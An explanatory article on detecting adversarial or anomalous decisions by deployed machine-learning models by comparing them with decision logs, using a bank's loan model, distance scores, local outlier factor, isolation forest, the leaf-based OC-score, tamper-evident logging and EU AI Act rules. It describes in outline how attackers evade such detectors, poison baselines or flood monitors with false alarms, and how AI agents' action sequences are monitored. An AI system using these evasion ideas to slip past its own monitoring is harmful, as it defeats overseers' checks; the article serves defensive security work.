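# Using logs of past decisions to detect anomalous or adversarial decisions by deployed machine-learning systems

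## What a decision log is and why past decisions can expose an attack

A decision log records the decisions a deployed machine-learning model has made, with the input, output and circumstances of each. Organisations keep these logs to handle customer complaints, support audits and fix faults, among other reasons. The logs can also help detect attacks. If someone manipulates an input to get a wrong decision from the model, that decision may resemble none of the earlier ones, and comparing it with the log can then reveal the manipulation.

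Suppose a bank uses a model made of 50 decision trees to approve or refuse loans. Each tree puts the application through a branching series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the income is above 30,000, until it reaches an end point called a leaf. Each leaf has a value, and the model approves the loan if the values of the 50 leaves reached add up to a high enough sum. An application with a middling income and few debts comes in, and the model approves it with high confidence. The bank then compares the leaves it reached with those of 200,000 earlier approvals. Even the most similar one ended in a different leaf in 31 of the 50 trees, whereas an ordinary approval usually has a close match that differs in three or four. A loan officer would see nothing wrong with the form, and the bank can tell only from its log that the model has never approved an application with a similar combination of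 leaves.

Devos, Meert and Davis (2022), in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, built a detector on this comparison, using training examples that the model had classified correctly rather than a log of live decisions. A bank that uses its log instead gets records of real use, but does not know whether every logged decision was right.

### The terms

A model decision is the output a model returns for one input, such as "approve" or "refuse", or "fraud" or "no fraud". Most models can also return a confidence, a number usually between 0 and 1 that indicates how strongly the model favours that output over the alternatives.

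A model's confidence is not enough to reveal an attack. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) gives the example of a medical insurer whose model sorts people into three classes: high risk of cancer, high risk of diabetes and low risk. Given the records of a patient who is only nearsighted, the model still has to pick one of the three. High confidence means only that no other label the model learned was a close competitor, and its training data may have had no bearing on the case. An attacker can exploit this because changes to the input can raise or lower a modern neural network's confidence almost at will. Past decisions provide a check that does not depend on the model's confidence.

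An adversarial input is one that someone has deliberately built to make a model decide wrongly. Devos and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires that the altered input differs only slightly from an original, that the model classifies the original correctly, and that the altered version gets a different output. In the loan case, the original would be an application that the bank rightly refused, and the adversarial input would be the same application with a few figures changed slightly. The stricter definition suits experiments because it lets researchers generate hundreds of attacks, but it leaves out inputs that an attacker invents from scratch, which the broader definition includes. These attacks are also called evasion attacks, and the taxonomy that Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) compiled for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology covers them.

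To compare a new decision with old ones, the operator selects a reference set of decision records from the log. This set and the statistics and thresholds computed from it form the baseline. The comparison yields an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the new decision is relative to the baseline. In the loan case, the score was 31, the number of trees in which the application and its nearest predecessor follow different paths. If the score reaches the threshold, the system raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of ordinary decisions that do.

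The detection rate and the false-alarm rate move together as the threshold changes. Suppose five ordinary applications score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 19, and three attacks score 12, 17 and 31. With the threshold at 10, all three attacks raise an alarm, and so does one of the five ordinary applications. With the threshold at 20, there are no false alarms, but the system misses two of the three attacks. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold gives the ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve, and the area under it summarizes the plot in one number. That area equals the chance that a randomly drawn attack scores higher than a randomly drawn ordinary decision. In this example the attack scores higher in 13 of the 15 possible pairs, so the area is 0.87. The area is 0.5 for a score that is no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

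Researchers like this figure because they don't have to choose a threshold to compute it. A bank still has to choose one, and because ordinary applications vastly outnumber attacks, even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce so many false alarms that the real ones are hard to find.

### Unusual is not the same as hostile

The bank wants to know whether somebody is attacking it. An anomaly score measures only how unusual a decision is, so it can flag harmless decisions and miss attacks that look ordinary.

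| | Harmless | Hostile |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | A salaried employee with few debts applies for a car loan. | A thief applies in the name of an ordinary customer and gives that customer's true particulars. |
| **Unusual** | A farmer whose whole income arrives in one month of the year applies for the first time. | An applicant has adjusted several figures by small amounts until the model's refusal turned into an approval. |

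The score can separate the upper row from the lower one, but not the left column from the right. The farmer therefore causes a false alarm, and the thief using someone else's identity gets the loan without triggering an alarm.

Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar (2009), in *Anomaly Detection*, a survey of the field, define anomalies as patterns that do not conform to a well-defined notion of normal behaviour. The definition does not mention intent, and the causes they list range from card fraud and break-ins to system breakdowns. In one of their examples, a shopper spends about $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week. A $1,000 bill in July is an anomaly, although the same sum in December is not. The July bill may mean a stolen card or a new refrigerator, and the transaction record alone is not enough to tell which.

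Somebody therefore has to investigate what the score flags. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), a guide for security reviews at Microsoft, recommends that engineers be able to detect anomalous and malicious entries in their data and tell the two apart. One of its review questions is whether a team could find out why the confidence of a model's output had suddenly dropped, and which data had caused the drop. A team without a log has little evidence for answering that question. The guide also describes attackers who deliberately send inputs that set off masses of false alerts, so that the people monitoring the system can no longer pick out the genuine ones.

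### The assumption behind the method, and where it fails

The method assumes that attacks produce decisions unlike ordinary ones. Devos and colleagues give a reason to expect this in models built from trees. The California housing dataset has eight features and about 20,600 examples, but a model of only six small trees trained on it has 62,248 possible combinations of leaves. With seven trees the number is 173,826, and with eight it is 385,214. Most combinations therefore never occur in the training data. In a model that decides on applications, an honest application that deserves approval tends to land in leaves that mostly count towards approval. An attacker who starts from a refused application and shifts a few values just far enough to get it approved changes the outcome of several tests at once, which produces a mixture of leaves that honest applications do not.

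If most combinations have never occurred, many honest newcomers will also produce a new one, so novelty alone is little evidence of an attack. The detector therefore measures how far a new combination lies from the nearest known one instead of only checking whether it has appeared before.

The argument applies to attackers who care only about the model's output. An attacker who knows or suspects that a detector exists also wants to look ordinary, and Chandola and colleagues list this adaptation among the basic difficulties of anomaly detection. An input that must both fool the model and resemble past approvals is harder to find than one that only has to fool the model. How much harder depends on the score, and no general guarantee exists. The thief in the table does not face this difficulty, because every field of his application is ordinary. He lies only about who is submitting it, and a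 log that holds nothing about the sender cannot reveal that.

An attacker often needs many attempts to find an input that works, and a long run of attempts is conspicuous in the log. But attacks found on one model frequently work on another, so an attacker can practise on a separate copy. Marshall and colleagues point out that there may then be no discernible traffic from the attacker at all. The log holds only the finished input, and the defender has one chance to notice it.

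The assumption also depends on a baseline that represents honest, current use. If the bank starts lending to students, honest applications will look strange (drift). An attacker who has placed enough of his own records in the log will make his later attacks look familiar (baseline poisoning).

### Where the idea comes from

Computer security researchers proposed looking for attacks in logs long before machine-learning systems needed such a method. *A Historical Perspective*, a book chapter on intrusion detection, dates the idea to 1980, when James P. Anderson wrote in a report for a classified customer that audit records, the logs a computer keeps of its users' activity, could help to identify misuse. The chapter calls Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* seminal and dates it to 1986, though it appeared in a journal in February 1987. Denning (1987) started from the hypothesis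 that abnormal patterns in a system's audit records can reveal break-ins and other abuse. Her model includes statistical profiles of how each user or program normally behaves towards files and other resources, along with rules for learning those profiles from the records and detecting departures from them. It does not depend on any particular system, vulnerability or kind of intrusion. The method for machine-learning models is the same in outline, with decision records in place of audit records and a baseline in place of the profiles.

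Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998), in *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, compared the order of records rather than single records. A system call is a request that a running program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file. They found that short sequences of these calls separated normal from abnormal operation well for several common UNIX programs. They recorded normal behaviour both by putting a program through as many of its normal uses as possible and by monitoring it while real users worked with it.

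Machine learning came late to this tradition. In a keynote in October 2018, Papernot, then at Google Brain, went through the classic design principles for secure computer systems and asked what each would mean for machine learning. One of them, compromise recording, holds that a reliable record of a breach can sometimes replace elaborate measures to prevent it. He therefore called for auditing, by which he meant keeping better records and analysing them afterwards. The operator first decides what to log based on what the system must be secure against, and an analyser then searches the log for violations. He thought auditing would probably become an important part of machine-learning security, as it is for search engines and spam filters, which do little to check who is sending a query. He also expected attackers to target the logs, which therefore have to be tamperproof. He said that how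 to build such a system was largely an open problem.

In February 2019, Microsoft (2019) announced a research paper on securing its own AI products. The company argued that AI needs built-in forensic capabilities, chiefly so that businesses can explain its decisions to customers and defend them legally. It said that these capabilities, combined with tools that trace the origin of data, could also serve as an early form of "AI intrusion detection" by letting engineers establish when a classifier made a decision, what data influenced it and whether that data was trustworthy. This would help engineers reconstruct decisions afterwards, but it falls short of continuously comparing each new decision with past ones. Microsoft also acknowledged that machine-learning models are largely unable to distinguish malicious input from harmless but anomalous data.

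The next year, Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) showed in *Adversarial Machine Learning* how little of this had reached practice. They interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which does not match its results. One security analyst said that attacks on models looked "futuristic" compared with the phishing and malware of an ordinary week. The sample was small, left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States and Europe. It also leaned heavily towards finance, health care, government and other security-sensitive fields, so the wider economy was probably no better prepared.

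Siva Kumar and colleagues took up Papernot's call and made it more practical. Security teams already collect events from across an organisation in security information and event management (SIEM) systems, where they can search for anomalies such as a program that should not be running on a given machine. Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted machine-learning systems to send their events to the same place. They recommended that developers identify their model's high-impact activities, run the attacks they fear most against it, and check that they can trace the resulting events in the records back to the attack. Running the attacks matters because a log that has not been tested this way may lack the field that would have revealed a real one. The paper left open which artefacts an investigator should examine after an attack, such as the model file, the queries or the training data.

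The same paper asked for a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and in October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, presented a framework for one. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) quotes MITRE's director of machine-learning research, who called it a first step. Tools for sending a model's records to the security team have since become commercial products. By January 2026 Microsoft was promoting Sentinel, its SIEM system, as the place to gather the audit logs of generative-AI services, and its cloud security benchmark listed monitoring and detection among its controls for AI. These are a vendor's descriptions of its own products and standards, and they show that tools for collecting the logs exist, but not that the tools catch attacks.

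### Three comparisons

Operators compare different things depending on the attack. The bank in the opening case compared one decision with past decisions, which is enough when a single input is unusual on its own.

Detecting an attacker who keeps changing his query until the model approves it requires comparing each query with recent ones. For example, 500 near-identical loan applications within an hour are suspicious even if each one looks ordinary. Chandola and colleagues call such a group a collective anomaly. Papernot similarly suggested logging queries that match a model's training data, since a burst of them may come from somebody trying to find out whose records the developers used. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to tell an attacker's reconnaissance from legitimate use. Stateful detection defences, which look for such patterns, have to deal with this problem.

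AI agents carry out tasks in many steps and call on other software as they go, so each sequence of actions must be compared with earlier sequences. An agent at the bank may routinely read customers' files and send e-mails to outside addresses. If it has never done one directly after the other in an earlier task, the order of the steps is the only thing in the log that could seem suspicious.

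## What the log records and how a reference set is drawn from it

All three comparisons depend on what the operator stored when the model made its decision. A bank that kept only the outputs can count its approvals, but it cannot tell whether a new approval resembles the earlier ones. The bank cannot add missing fields to old records, so it has to decide what to store before it knows which attack to expect.

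### The fields of a decision record

A usable record of a loan decision has eight fields.

| Field | Example | What the bank cannot do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:32:07 | Find bursts of similar queries |
| Caller | Customer account, session number | Link several queries to one sender |
| Input | The application form and the features computed from it | Measure how unusual the application is |
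| Output | Approve | Compare approvals with approvals |
| Confidence | 0.91 | Notice a sudden change in confidence |
| Model version | 4.2 | Tell a changed model from changed applicants |
| Settings | The sum needed for approval | Reproduce the decision |
| Later outcome | Repaid, defaulted or reported as fraud | Check whether the decision was right |

Most of these fields also appear in OWASP's *Input threats*, part of the non-profit's free guide to AI security. Its "monitor use" control covers the request (the input, the preprocessing steps and any detection signals), the processing (model version, prompt version, execution time and errors) and the response (the output and any filtering or blocking). It has no field for how a decision turned out months later. An investigator can often work without that field, but a bank needs it if it wants to compare new decisions only with past ones it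 knows to be right.

The bank should store the input both as it arrived and as the model received it. Software fills in blanks, converts currencies and computes ratios before the model receives the input, and an attacker may exploit an error in that processing. Storing the original form also lets the bank rebuild the matrix when a later model uses different features.

OWASP advises operators to obscure the confidence they return to callers, because many attacks rely on detailed output. The log must still record the exact figure, so anyone who can read the log has information the operator withholds from everyone else.

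OWASP also recommends logging when a model is updated, rolled back to an earlier version or given different safeguards. If anomaly scores jump on the morning the bank installs version 4.3, the update is a more likely cause than an attack. Logs for AI agents need additional fields for tool calls, their arguments and their order.

### From records to a matrix

The matrix contains only numbers, so each field used in the comparison has to become one or more numeric columns. Income can be used as it is, but time of day has to be converted, because 23:50 and 00:10 are 20 minutes apart but look almost a day apart as numbers. The usual remedy is to represent the time as a point on a circle, as on a 24-hour clock face, and use the point's two coordinates as columns.

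A categorical field gets one column for each possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Numbering the values (salaried 1, self-employed 2, retired 3) would put a retired applicant twice as far from a salaried one as a self-employed applicant is, and that difference has no meaning. The encoding also needs a spare column for values that have never occurred. Without it, a new and possibly suspicious value would get a 0 in every column for that field.

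A language model usually converts free text, such as the stated purpose of the loan, into an embedding, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Counting words is simpler and easier to explain to an auditor, but it treats "car" and "vehicle" as unrelated.

Here are four past decisions and a new one, record 5. The debt share is the part of the applicant's income that goes towards repaying debts.

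| Record | Income (euros) | Debt share | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38,000 | 0.22 | Salaried | Approve |
| 2 | 52,000 | 0.30 | Salaried | Approve |
| 3 | 41,000 | 0.25 | Self-employed | Approve |
| 4 | 27,000 | 0.48 | Salaried | Refuse |
| 5 (new) | 38,500 | 0.58 | Salaried | Approve |

One simple way to compare two rows is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in each column. On the raw figures, the closest match to record 5 is record 1, at a distance of 500.0001. Almost all of that distance comes from the 500-euro difference in income. The debt shares differ by 0.36, a very large gap between two borrowers, but this adds only 0.0001.

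To prevent this, the bank puts the columns on a common scale. It subtracts the column's mean from each value and divides the result by the column's standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the mean. Suppose that in the whole log the mean income is 40,000 with a standard deviation of 10,000, and the mean debt share is 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The five records then become this matrix:

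| Record | Income | Debt share | Salaried | Self-employed | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 0.00 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1.30 | 1.80 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (new) | −0.15 | 2.80 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the four input columns, the closest match to record 5 is now record 4, a refusal, at a distance of 1.52. The closest approval is record 2, at 3.11. The model has therefore approved an application that is more like one it refused than any other it approved, which the raw figures did not show.

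The means and standard deviations are part of the baseline, so the bank has to apply the same stored values to every new decision. A few very large incomes can inflate the standard deviation so much that the differences between ordinary applicants almost vanish. The median and the spread of the middle half of the values are safer for a column like this.

Scaling also requires judging how much each column should matter. Equal scales give each column a similar influence, so 300 columns of text embedding will outweigh income and debt share unless the bank reduces their weight. The tree-based detector in the opening example avoids this problem because it compares applications by whether they reach the same leaf.

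### Choosing the reference set

If the reference set contains all past decisions, record 5 is 1.52 from record 4 and may pass as ordinary. If the set contains only approvals, record 5's score rises to 3.11. Adding the output as a fifth column to the full set helps little, because the distance to record 4 rises only to 1.82. A separate set for each output is therefore better for catching inputs that push a model from one answer to another. However, an output the model rarely gives will have few records to compare with.

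The bank can also divide its records by customer group. A single reference set for everyone can produce many false alarms in small groups. Suppose 2 per cent of applicants are farmers, and 30 per cent of honest farmers trigger an alarm. If the rate among all other honest applicants is about 0.4 per cent, the overall false-alarm rate is only 1 per cent, and the bank will not see the problem unless it calculates the rate for each group. A separate set for farmers removes most of these alarms. But if applicants select their own group by ticking a box, an attacker can choose the group in which their figures look most ordinary.

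It is harder to decide whether to include all decisions or only those the bank has confirmed as correct. A set of all decisions is large and current, but it also contains any attack that nobody noticed. If the attacker repeats the attack, the second application will closely match the first, which is already in the set.

Using only confirmed decisions avoids this problem but has serious drawbacks. A loan may take years to repay, so the confirmed set consists of old loans, and new kinds of customers look anomalous by comparison. The set also contains no refusals, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay. A compromise is to admit a decision after a waiting period, such as 90 days without a report of fraud. This excludes attacks that are discovered quickly, but still admits frauds that take longer to discover.

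A larger reference set is more likely to contain a close match for an honest but unusual applicant. It also gives an attacker more records to resemble and takes longer to search. A bank that draws a random sample of 10,000 from 200,000 records will keep about 10 of the 200 that belong to a small group, and applications from other members of that group may then trigger alarms. The bank can prevent this for the groups it has thought of by sampling each one separately and keeping a minimum number of records from each.

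The last choice is how far back to go. For most of the year, a three-month window leaves out Christmas, and it may also miss the one month of the year when a farmer gets paid. A ten-year window can include too much. If applications under a government subsidy scheme were common until it closed three years ago, a fraudulent application under it today will still closely match many records.

Old records may also come from an earlier version of the model, whose confidences and leaves mean something different. The bank can run the old inputs through the current version and store the new results, if it has kept those inputs. Even a well-chosen window goes out of date, so the bank has to renew the set from time to time.

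### Protecting the log from alteration

An attacker who has fooled the model may want to delete the evidence, or to change old records so that the next attack resembles them. Append-only storage accepts new records but does not let anyone change or delete old ones through the normal interface. The server that runs the model has permission only to add records, so an intruder who takes over that server cannot tamper with earlier ones, though an administrator of the storage system may still be able to.

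A hash chain makes such rewriting visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same fingerprint. The fingerprint of each record also covers the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, r_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the record at position $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $h_i$ is the resulting fingerprint. If somebody changes record 3, the stored fingerprints for that record and every later one no longer match the log. An administrator who controls the whole log could recompute all the fingerprints, or cut off the last hundred records without breaking the chain.

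The bank therefore has to regularly deposit the latest fingerprint with somebody he doesn't control. An auditor can later recompute the chain up to the deposited value, and a mismatch means someone has altered the log. Records added since the last deposit can still be altered without detection.

OWASP also describes signed receipts. For each decision, the system computes a hash of the input, the output and the processing context, such as the model version and its parameters, and signs it with a secret key. An independent time-stamping service certifies when the hash existed, so the key holder cannot backdate a record.

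The receipt has to cover all these parts together. If it covered only the output, "approve", an insider could replace the manipulated application in the log with an ordinary one, and the signature would still be valid. If it covered the input and output but not the model version, nobody could tell afterwards which model had made the mistake, since version 4.1 may have refused what version 4.2 approved.

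OWASP adds that a signature on the response alone proves little when a model's answers involve some randomness, because the same input can produce different outputs. Even a complete receipt may not let an investigator reproduce such a model's answer unless the settings include the random seed, the number from which the random choices start.

These measures protect a record only after the system has written it. If an attacker sends a hundred applications under false names, the log will contain a hundred correctly signed records of them. An intruder who controls the model's server can make it sign false records or stop it from writing records at all.

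### What guidance and law require

MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks and defences that grew out of its 2020 framework with Microsoft, recommends logging. According to Prompt Risk DB, a third-party database that reproduces the entry, the mitigation "AI Telemetry Logging" calls for recording a deployed model's inputs and outputs. For agents, it also covers intermediate steps, data access, tool use, installation commands and the agent's identity. MITRE also expects logging to discourage attackers who want to remain undetected. This is plausible for attackers who risk losing their own accounts, but less so for those using stolen ones. The ATLAS entry and OWASP's control both cover collecting records, but the operator still has to work out how to draw a baseline from them.

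Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. The Act classifies systems that assess a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. Article 12 therefore generally does not apply to a bank's fraud filter, even though criminals have a strong incentive to attack it.

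Article 12 prescribes specific log contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must record the period of each use, the database searched, the input data that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Article 12 does not require a copy of every input, so a bank could probably comply with a log that has too little detail for the comparisons above.

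The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change the wording of Article 12 but postponed its application to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the safety laws in Annex I. Credit assessment is an Annex III use, and its previous date was 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review.

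The rules apply to systems already in service on the new date only if their design changes significantly from then on. A bank that installs a loan model in November 2027 and does not change its design may never have to comply. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The technical detail should come from two standards, both unfinished in mid-2026. The international one, ISO/IEC 24970, sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events, to be used with a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*. Voting closed on 10 February 2026 on an earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) reported on 5 June that the standard had just reached the final-draft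 stage. In January, iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* gave 14 June 2027 as the European edition's publication date.

The other standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), is a European draft that went out for comment in May. It has separate parts on which events to log, how to store them and for how long, and how to protect the log and people's privacy. Smith explains that such European standards create a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume a company that follows them meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. Until such a standard is in place, companies have to interpret Article 12 for themselves.

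### Privacy and retention

A detector works best with complete records that go back years, but a loan model's log contains a lot of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. Banks keep these logs as part of the documentation required by financial-services law, so they may have to keep them longer. OWASP cites Article 12 as calling for records over several years, but the article gives no number of years.

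Six months is short for a baseline because it covers only half the seasons. Few loans go bad that quickly, so a bank that deletes everything after six months will hardly ever have a confirmed set.

Storing hashes in place of personal data solves only part of the problem. OWASP recommends it for systems that look up documents and pass extracts to a language model, because confidential material could leak from a log of the full text. A hash is enough to trace an answer to its source document, but it is useless for measuring similarity, since changing an income from 38,500 to 38,501 gives a completely different hash. A plain hash also doesn't hide the data reliably, because someone who knows most of an application can try every plausible income until the hash matches. Adding a long random value to the data before hashing, and storing that value separately, prevents such guessing.

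Deleting the data in stages is more workable. The bank might keep the full application and the caller's identity for the first six months, then only the rows of the matrix, without names, and later only the mean and standard deviation of each column. Once the applications are deleted, the bank can no longer run old cases through a new model. Without the callers' identities, it cannot link queries from the same sender, and without the rows, it cannot search for a nearest match. If the hash chain covers a fingerprint of each application instead of the application itself, the bank can delete the application without breaking the chain.

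Rows can still identify customers after the names are removed, because a combination of income, occupation and postcode may fit only one person. The risk is greatest for unusual customers such as the farmer. Their rows also prevent false alarms about similar applicants, so a bank that deletes them early to protect privacy will send more honest customers to an investigator.

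## Measuring how far a new decision lies from past ones

Once the bank has a matrix and a reference set, it needs a rule for turning each new row into an anomaly score. The simplest rule is nearest-neighbour distance, the distance from the new row to the closest row in the reference set. This rule gave record 5, the approval of an applicant with heavy debts, its score of 3.11 against past approvals.

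One close match is weak evidence that a decision is ordinary, because the match may itself be an unnoticed attack. Many detectors therefore use the distance to the k-th closest record in the log, where the operator chooses k. With k = 2, record 5 scores 3.60 instead of 3.11. An attacker then needs two similar records in the log to keep the score low, or twenty with k = 20. Honest newcomers need just as many, so a high k can cause more false alarms in small groups such as the farmers.

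### Crowded and sparse regions

The same distance can be large in one part of the matrix and small in another. Suppose income is the only column. Four pensioners in the log have incomes of 30,000, 30,100, 30,200 and 30,300 euros, and four self-employed applicants have 50,000, 54,000, 58,000 and 62,000. A new applicant with 31,300 is 1,000 euros from the nearest pensioner, ten times the gap between neighbouring pensioners. Another with 66,000 is 4,000 euros from the nearest self-employed applicant, the same as the gap between neighbours in that group. Nearest-neighbour distance therefore makes the second applicant look more unusual, although the first is further away relative to the local spacing.

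*LOF* (Breunig, Kriegel and colleagues, 2000) proposed the local outlier factor for data whose groups differ in density. Its example has 400 points in a loose group, 100 in a tight one, and a stray point just outside the tight group. If the stray is closer to the tight group than the 400 points are to one another, no single distance cut-off can flag the stray without also flagging the loose group.

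The local outlier factor compares how crowded a row's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The calculation starts by finding the k nearest neighbours of each row. The distance from a row $p$ to a neighbour $o$ then counts as at least the distance from $o$ to its own k-th neighbour:

$$\text{reach}_k(p,o)=\max\{k\text{-distance}(o),\ d(p,o)\}$$

This keeps small random differences between very close rows from affecting the result much. The local density of $p$, written $\text{lrd}_k(p)$, is 1 divided by the average of these distances over its neighbours $N_k(p)$. The factor is the average density of the neighbours relative to the density of $p$:

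$$\text{LOF}_k(p)=\frac{1}{|N_k(p)|}\sum_{o\in N_k(p)}\frac{\text{lrd}_k(o)}{\text{lrd}_k(p)}$$

With k = 2, the applicant with 31,300 euros has an average distance of 1,050, and the two nearest pensioners have average distances of 150 each, so the factor is 1,050 / 150 = 7. The applicant with 66,000 euros has an average distance of 8,000, compared with 6,000 for the nearest neighbours, so the factor is only 1.33. A row deep inside an evenly spaced group scores close to 1.

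If a customer submits the same form several times, the log may contain more than k identical rows. Each row's average distance to its k nearest neighbours is then zero, which makes its density infinite. To avoid this, Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at different positions.

### Isolation forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, try to separate each record from the rest, whereas most earlier methods built a profile of normal records and looked for departures from it. The algorithm draws a random sample from the reference set, picks a column at random, and splits the sample at a random value between the column's lowest and highest. It then splits each part in the same way until every record is alone or the tree of splits reaches a set depth. Records far from the others tend to be alone after fewer splits than records in a crowd.

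The algorithm builds many such trees and sends the new row down each of them. If $\bar h(x)$ is the average number of splits on the row's path and $c(n)$ the number to expect for a sample of $n$ records, the score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(n)}$$

For a sample of 256 records, $c(n)$ is about 10.2. A record that is isolated after 4 splits scores 0.76, and one that needs 12 scores 0.44. If a tree stops before isolating a record, the algorithm adds an estimate of how many more splits the record would need.

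The bank doesn't have to put income and debt share on a common scale for this method, because each split uses only one column. For the same reason, the method is weaker at detecting a row whose values are each common but rare in combination.

### Comparing decisions by the leaves they reach

None of these scores takes the bank's model into account. Two changes of the same size in the matrix of inputs can affect the model differently. Suppose 20 of the model's 50 trees test whether income is above 30,000 euros. If an applicant raises his stated income by 200 euros, from 29,900 to 30,100, the application can land in a different leaf in all 20 trees. An increase of 200 euros from 33,100 to 33,300 may not change the leaf in any tree.

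The detector from the opening example measures distance in leaves instead. Devos and colleagues call the ordered list of leaves that an input reaches its output configuration, and their measure the OC-score. Each row of the reference matrix holds one leaf number per tree, so the bank's matrix would have 50 columns. To score a new input $x$, the detector takes the label $\hat y$ that the model predicts, selects the reference rows $R_{\hat y}$ with that label, and counts in how many of the $M$ trees each row has a different leaf. This count is the Hamming distance, and the score is the smallest one:

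$$\text{OC-score}(x)=\min_{o'\in R_{\hat y}}\ \sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[l_m\neq l'_m\right]$$

Here $l_m$ is the leaf that $x$ reaches in tree $m$, $l'_m$ is the leaf in the reference row $o'$, and the bracket equals 1 if the two leaves differ and 0 if they match.

For example, a model has six trees and three past approvals. New decision A reaches the leaves (3,1,4,2,5,2), and new decision B reaches (1,4,4,3,2,2). The model approves both.

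| Past approval | Leaves | Trees in which A differs | Trees in which B differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (3,1,4,2,5,1) | 1 | 5 |
| Second | (3,1,4,2,2,1) | 2 | 4 |
| Third | (3,2,4,2,5,1) | 2 | 5 |

A scores 1 and B scores 4. The leaf numbers are only labels, so leaf 5 is no further from leaf 1 than leaf 2 is. The count also weights every tree equally, although some may contribute far more to the model's decision than others.

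The reference rows in the experiments were correctly classified training examples, and the learning algorithm had chosen the trees' tests to fit them. An honest new application is therefore probably somewhat further from these rows than the rows are from one another. If so, a bank that judged new scores by the distances among training rows would raise too many alarms.

This way of measuring distance goes back to random forests, Leo Breiman's well-known tree method. The method came with a proximity measure, which *Random-Forest-Induced Graph Neural Networks for Tabular Learning* (2026) defines as the proportion of trees in which two records reach the same leaf. Decision B shares two of six leaves with its closest match, so their proximity is one third. Researchers had used this measure to group records and find outliers, but Devos and colleagues knew of no earlier use against adversarial inputs.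 Neural networks have no leaves, so detectors for them can compare internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output.

### Why attacks should stand out

The OC-score is useful only if an attack changes more leaves than an innocent change of the same size. Devos and colleagues tested this by altering 100 correctly classified examples in two ways. One alteration flipped the model's answer, and the other randomly changed the same number of features by up to the same amount. They repeated this on five splits of the data. Overall, the changes that flipped the answer altered far more leaves. The gap was narrower on data with few features, where a random change is more likely to hit a feature that many trees use.

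*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, a later, peer-reviewed version of the work by Devos, Perini and colleagues, proves that inputs with unlikely leaf combinations have a higher expected score than other inputs. The proof assumes that no two tests in the ensemble are identical, and that combinations close to an unlikely one are also less likely to contain a reference example. The theorem does not cover attacks that stay within common combinations, so it supports the method only to the extent that real attacks produce unlikely ones.

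### How well the OC-score did in experiments

Devos and colleagues used eight public datasets with between 5 and 784 features and between 4,600 and 581,000 examples. The datasets included spam, speech sounds and pictures of handwritten digits, but no loan applications. On each dataset they trained three kinds of tree ensemble. XGBoost adds trees one after another to correct the errors of the earlier ones, a random forest trains its trees separately on random samples, and GROOT is a random forest designed to resist adversarial inputs.

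They trained each model on four fifths of the data and attacked examples from the remaining fifth, rotating so that each fifth was attacked once. They used three sets of 500 adversarial inputs. In the first, each input was changed by the smallest amount that could flip the model's answer. The other two allowed changes of up to two and five times the median of those amounts. The detectors had to tell each set from 2,500 ordinary examples, or about 1,000 on the two smallest datasets.

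The evaluation compared the OC-score with four other methods: the local outlier factor, the isolation forest, ambiguity and ML-LOO. Ambiguity flags decisions in which the model has little confidence. ML-LOO, which comes from research on neural networks, sets one feature at a time to zero, records how much the model's predicted probability changes, and treats a wide spread of these changes as a sign of an attack.

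The OC-score did best overall, and its results stayed stable as the changes grew. In nearly all cases it also detected more attacks than any rival at the same false-alarm rate. The later version gives exact figures from new experiments, which replaced two of the datasets and used four different attack methods. In these experiments, the OC-score's area under the ROC curve for XGBoost ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 across datasets, compared with 0.74 to 0.96 for ambiguity. The OC-score's lowest result for any ensemble was 0.85.

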